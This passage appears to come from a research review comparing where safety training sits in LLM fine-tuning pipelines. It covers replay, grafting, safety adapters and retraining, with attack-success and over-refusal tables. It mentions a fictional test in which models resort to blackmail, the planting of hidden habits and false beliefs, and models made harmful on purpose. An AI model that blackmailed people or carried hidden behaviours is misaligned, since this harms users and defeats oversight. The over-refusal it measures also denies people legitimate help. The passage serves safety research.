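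A-GEM also stores safety examples, but uses them for the same projection as gradient surgery. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no safety data, because it keeps the model's internal states on the task examples close to those of the aligned model. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for safety. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with attack success before each slash and task accuracy after it.

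| Attack success / task accuracy (%) | School mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

DER and A-GEM removed nearly all the damage to safety. According to the paper's text, they lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but its table shows drops of 2.8 and 2.2 points in mathematics. Even these drops could be due to chance, since the test had 500 questions and each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

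For harmless data, A-GEM looks at least as good as DER. It was slightly less safe on two of the three tasks but more accurate on all three. The team prefers DER mainly because it kept the model safer when a tenth of the training data was harmful, which matters less to a customer with clean data. In that test, A-GEM's attack success rate rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%, while DER's was at most 5.9%.

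The memory of safety examples can be small. By default, it was 5% of the size of the task data, or 250 examples for mathematics. Cutting it to 50 examples raised DER's attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%, even with harmful examples in the training data. This fits the order-swapping experiment with Llama 2, in which training again on 5% of the safety data restored most of the lost safety accuracy.

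Over-refusal is the clearest drawback. After training on mathematics with some harmful examples mixed in, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include the aligned model's rate before fine-tuning, so DER may have preserved existing over-refusal rather than caused it.

Replay suits companies that run a fine-tuning service, since they control the training and own the safety data. Customers who train an open-weight model themselves can also use replay with a public safety dataset. Alssum and colleagues show that replay prevents forgetting, but they report no results for a copy of the model that skipped the initial safety stage, so they don't show whether that stage made mathematics harder to learn.

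### Safety in every stage

A developer who controls the whole pipeline can include safety data in several stages from the beginning, as the Olmo 3 team did. The team's recipe for ordinary chat models, which Tice and colleagues reproduce, uses 2.1 million SFT examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of its safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the SFT examples (0.5%) and 2,203 of the preference pairs (1.5%).

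Safety data makes up 4% of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, close to the 5% used in the replay experiments. Alssum and colleagues cite earlier work which found that up to 5% was enough to maintain safety and that larger shares could cause over-refusal. But Olmo's developers have not published a comparison between spreading the safety data over several stages and using all of it in one. The closest evidence comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who had success when they mixed safety examples into every later task. Their method also kept the model's outputs close to its original ones, so the mixing may not explain all of the success.

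Smaller teams often start from someone else's finished model, so their safety training comes at the end. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) adds the same multilingual safety data to several released models, including Olmo 3 7B, first through SFT and then through preference training. The data includes harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Without part of this mix, nearly all the short requests in the safety data would be answered with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse short requests in general.

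*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model whose developers used safety SFT after three failed attempts at preference training with DPO. In one attempt, the model learned to rank safe answers above unsafe ones almost perfectly on its training pairs, but its own replies did not change. The developers attribute this to a strong existing tendency to comply and a small dataset. High training scores therefore don't show that a safety stage has worked, wherever it comes in the pipeline.

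### Training the task on the base model

If both the base model and the aligned model are available, a developer can avoid training the aligned one at all. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call their version of this grafting. They fine-tune the base model, record how its weights change, and add that change to the aligned model:

θ<sub>grafted</sub> = θ<sub>aligned</sub> + α(θ<sub>base, fine-tuned</sub> − θ<sub>base</sub>)

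The strength α is normally 1. The result then equals the base model plus two changes, one from the new training and one from the developer's original post-training. Grafting therefore imitates a pipeline in which the new training came first and the safety training last, but it doesn't require repeating the safety training.

For one small training step with learning rate η, the grafted update differs from the direct one by about

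ηH(θ<sub>aligned</sub> − θ<sub>base</sub>)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the task error. The two methods agree if the models are close together or the task error has little curvature between them. They differ where alignment has changed what the model needs to learn. If the aligned model refuses some of the training requests, direct training pushes it to stop refusing. A base model has few refusals to unlearn, so its update should contain little of that push. This could make grafting safer for refusals, but it is an inference from the formula, and the grafting experiments did not set out to test it.

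The team mostly used grafting to give models new beliefs or habits through synthetic documents. In one experiment, they taught Qwen3-14B five false claims. The last column of the table shows how strongly the model prefers one item over another, where 0 means it chooses at random. A sharp fall in this score is a common sign of damage from fine-tuning.

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | General ability and tool use | Strength of preferences |
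|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Direct training | 92.8 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| Direct training, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

The third row is the fairest comparison because the directly trained model had learned the claims about as well as the grafted one. Direct training had already lowered its general ability by 12.6 points, compared with 0.8 for grafting.

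Grafting did not always teach the intended behaviour as well as direct training. When Llama-3.3-70B was trained to show four hidden habits, such as promoting itself, direct training raised the score for those habits from 27.2 to 74.6, but grafting raised it only to 42.5. General ability fell by about 6 points with either method. Grafting may appear to disturb the model less partly because the model learns less from it.

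This weakness was worst with conversations, the usual format for a customer's data. Direct training on bad medical advice made Qwen3-14B give misaligned answers to 15.0% of unrelated questions. Grafting the same training produced only 0.13% at normal strength and 15.8% at three times that strength. Similar mismatches appeared with other chat data. A customer who grafts a set of mathematics conversations might therefore see little improvement unless they also tune α.

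The effect of safety documents can itself be grafted onto a model after SFT. Nutter and colleagues took a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about an AI constitution during midtraining. Its developers reported that before SFT, the model never resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. After SFT, it did so in 31.5% of trials, not far below the 37% for a model without the documents. When the team instead grafted on the effect of the documents after SFT, the rate was 1.2%. However, the team did not train the grafted model further, so its safety might be no more durable than before.

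### Does an aligned start hinder learning?

*Shadow-FT* (2025) applies the same idea to ordinary tasks, so it bears more directly than the other grafting work on whether alignment makes a model harder to teach. It reports that fine-tuning instruction-tuned models directly often produced only marginal gains and sometimes made them worse. It describes the base model as a good learner but a weak foundation without post-training, so it trains the base model and transfers the weight change to the instruction-tuned model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the weights of the two models differ by less than 2% on average, which may help explain why the transfer works.

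The comparison doesn't isolate safety training. An instruction-tuned model has also learned to hold a conversation, follow formatting rules, write at length and solve math and coding problems, often through preference training and RL as well as SFT. In the Olmo 3 example, about 96% of the SFT data had nothing to do with safety. If an instruction-tuned model learns poorly, that data is at least as plausible a cause as the safety examples.

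A small gain from fine-tuning is also weak evidence that a model learns poorly. An instruction-tuned model may have already practised the task and have less left to learn. If the customer's answers are worse than the developer's, further training could lower the model's score even if it learns those answers perfectly. A fair comparison would measure how fast each version learns material that is new to both.

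Nutter and colleagues trained the same synthetic habit into the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at several points in its pipeline and transferred each weight change to the final chat model. Changes learned after SFT, after preference training and on the final model all weakened the chat model's preferences, from 61.3 to between 31.9 and 44.2. The change learned before SFT did not weaken them (63.4). The vulnerability therefore appears once the model has had SFT, its first instruction training, and doesn't require preference training or RL. But this SFT stage mixes safety data with other training data, so the experiment doesn't show which part is responsible.

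The Olmo 3 data is public, so another team could find out by repeating that stage without the safety examples. *GIFT* (2026), a successor to *Shadow-FT*, weights each token in the base model's training by the instruction-tuned model's confidence in it, so that the resulting change fits the instruction-tuned model better.

### Restoring safety afterwards

If a customer's fine-tuned model no longer refuses reliably, one remedy is to add an adapter, a separately stored set of weight changes that restores safety. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made one by weakening the safety of a copy of an aligned model, then training LoRA matrices to restore the original behaviour. They kept the changes in the layers that responded most to harmful requests. For each new fine-tuned model, they used a few safety examples to adjust only one number per layer, the strength of the change.

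The experiments covered five models and four tasks, such as sorting news by topic. The average attack success rate rose from 32.2% before fine-tuning to 39.9% after it, but was 28.4% with the adapter. Task accuracy was 90.06% without the adapter and 90.12% with it.

The average makes the adapter look slightly better than it is. Accuracy fell in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and the average rose only because GLM-4-9B gained 5.9 points on news. Without that result, the average change was a drop of about 0.25 points, which is still very small. The safety benefit also varied. The attack success rate fell by 21.5 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3-8B it fell by 4.4 points, to roughly its level before fine-tuning.

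The 28.4% rate is high, but it depends heavily on the judge. With a different model as judge, 80 of 2,400 attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded after fine-tuning, or about 3%, compared with about 43% under the main judge. The adapter reduced the count from 80 to 11. Attack success fell under both judges, so the improvement is more credible than either percentage. Wang and colleagues advise checking whether such a model refuses too much, which their tests of accuracy and attack success would not reveal.

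Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, obtain the safety change by subtraction. They fine-tune an aligned model on harmful answers and subtract the result from the original, which leaves a vector Δ that points back towards safety. They then scale it to suit the fine-tuned model:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>fine-tuned</sub> + αe<sup>−s</sup>Δ, with α = 0.1 × ‖Δ<sub>task</sub>‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ<sub>task</sub> is the change from fine-tuning, so α makes the safety change a tenth as large as the task change. The score s measures how much the two changes overlap in a given layer, and a large overlap shrinks the safety change there. The team applied the method to three specialist models built on Llama 3 8B.

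| | Unsafe replies (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.2 → 4.6 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 → 1.8 | 59.7 → 59.9 |
| Medicine | 8.3 → 0.9 | 73.7 → 73.6 |

The results depend on the details of the method. RESTA, an older technique based on simple vector addition, raised the medical model's unsafe replies to 23.3% and lowered its task score by 12 points. When Wu and colleagues left the scaling out of their own method, the coding model stayed as unsafe as before. They didn't measure over-refusal in these comparisons.

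Both methods need an aligned model with the same architecture, but not the customer's training data. Wu's team also intends its method for models fine-tuned directly from a base model, so the specialist model need not have had any earlier safety training. Developers could therefore, in principle, leave safety training until after the task fine-tuning.

The more familiar remedy is another round of safety training. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared six methods for this on models they had deliberately made harmful. They used the same six methods for the harmful training, which gave 36 combinations for each model. Harmless fine-tuning may leave a model in a different state than harmful training does, so the results are only a rough guide to repairing a model that was harmlessly fine-tuned.

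DPO was usually the most effective method in Llama 3.1. It lowered the share of unsafe replies by 37 to 76 percentage points after four kinds of harmful training, but had no effect on models made harmful with LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory. The other methods reduced unsafe replies in those models by 18 to 32 points. DPO also lowered average scores on four tests of general ability by 4 to 12 points, more than either kind of safety adapter did. These weaknesses and the failures reported for *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* make DPO a risky default for repairs.

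Safety training can also make a model less safe if the model doesn't need it. Most of the harmful training had little effect on Gemma 2, but further safety training with ORPO raised its rate of unsafe replies by as much as 40 points. This may be because the preferred answers in the safety dataset only have to be less harmful than the rejected ones, so some may still be worse than the refusal Gemma would have given. A customer should therefore measure how often a fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests before trying to repair it.

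### How the orders compare

The figures below show what researchers have measured for each order, but they come from different models and tests, so we can't use them to rank the orders. "No evidence" means that none of the results discussed here answers the question.

| Order | Safety at the end | Skill at the task | Ease of making the model safe again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety last | Harmful replies fell from 60.4% to 0.8% or 30.8% | Reasoning fell from 63.4% to 32.5% or 56.3% | No evidence |
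| Safety first, no replay | Attack success of 6.2% to 66.0% | Little sign of harm in small tests | 10 to 50 safety examples restored refusals in one study |
| Safety first, with DER replay | Attack success of 0.5% to 0.7% | 1.0 to 2.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning | No evidence |
| Safety in every stage | Attack success of at most 2.1% in Llama | No evidence for later tasks | No evidence |
| Task on the base model, then grafting | No evidence for refusals after ordinary tasks | Less damage to general ability, but weak transfer of chat data | No evidence |
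| Safety adapter or vector afterwards | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 28.4%; unsafe replies from a coding model fell from 80.2% to 4.6% | Average change from a 2.7-point loss to a small gain | Works without full retraining, but no comparison with models that never had safety training |
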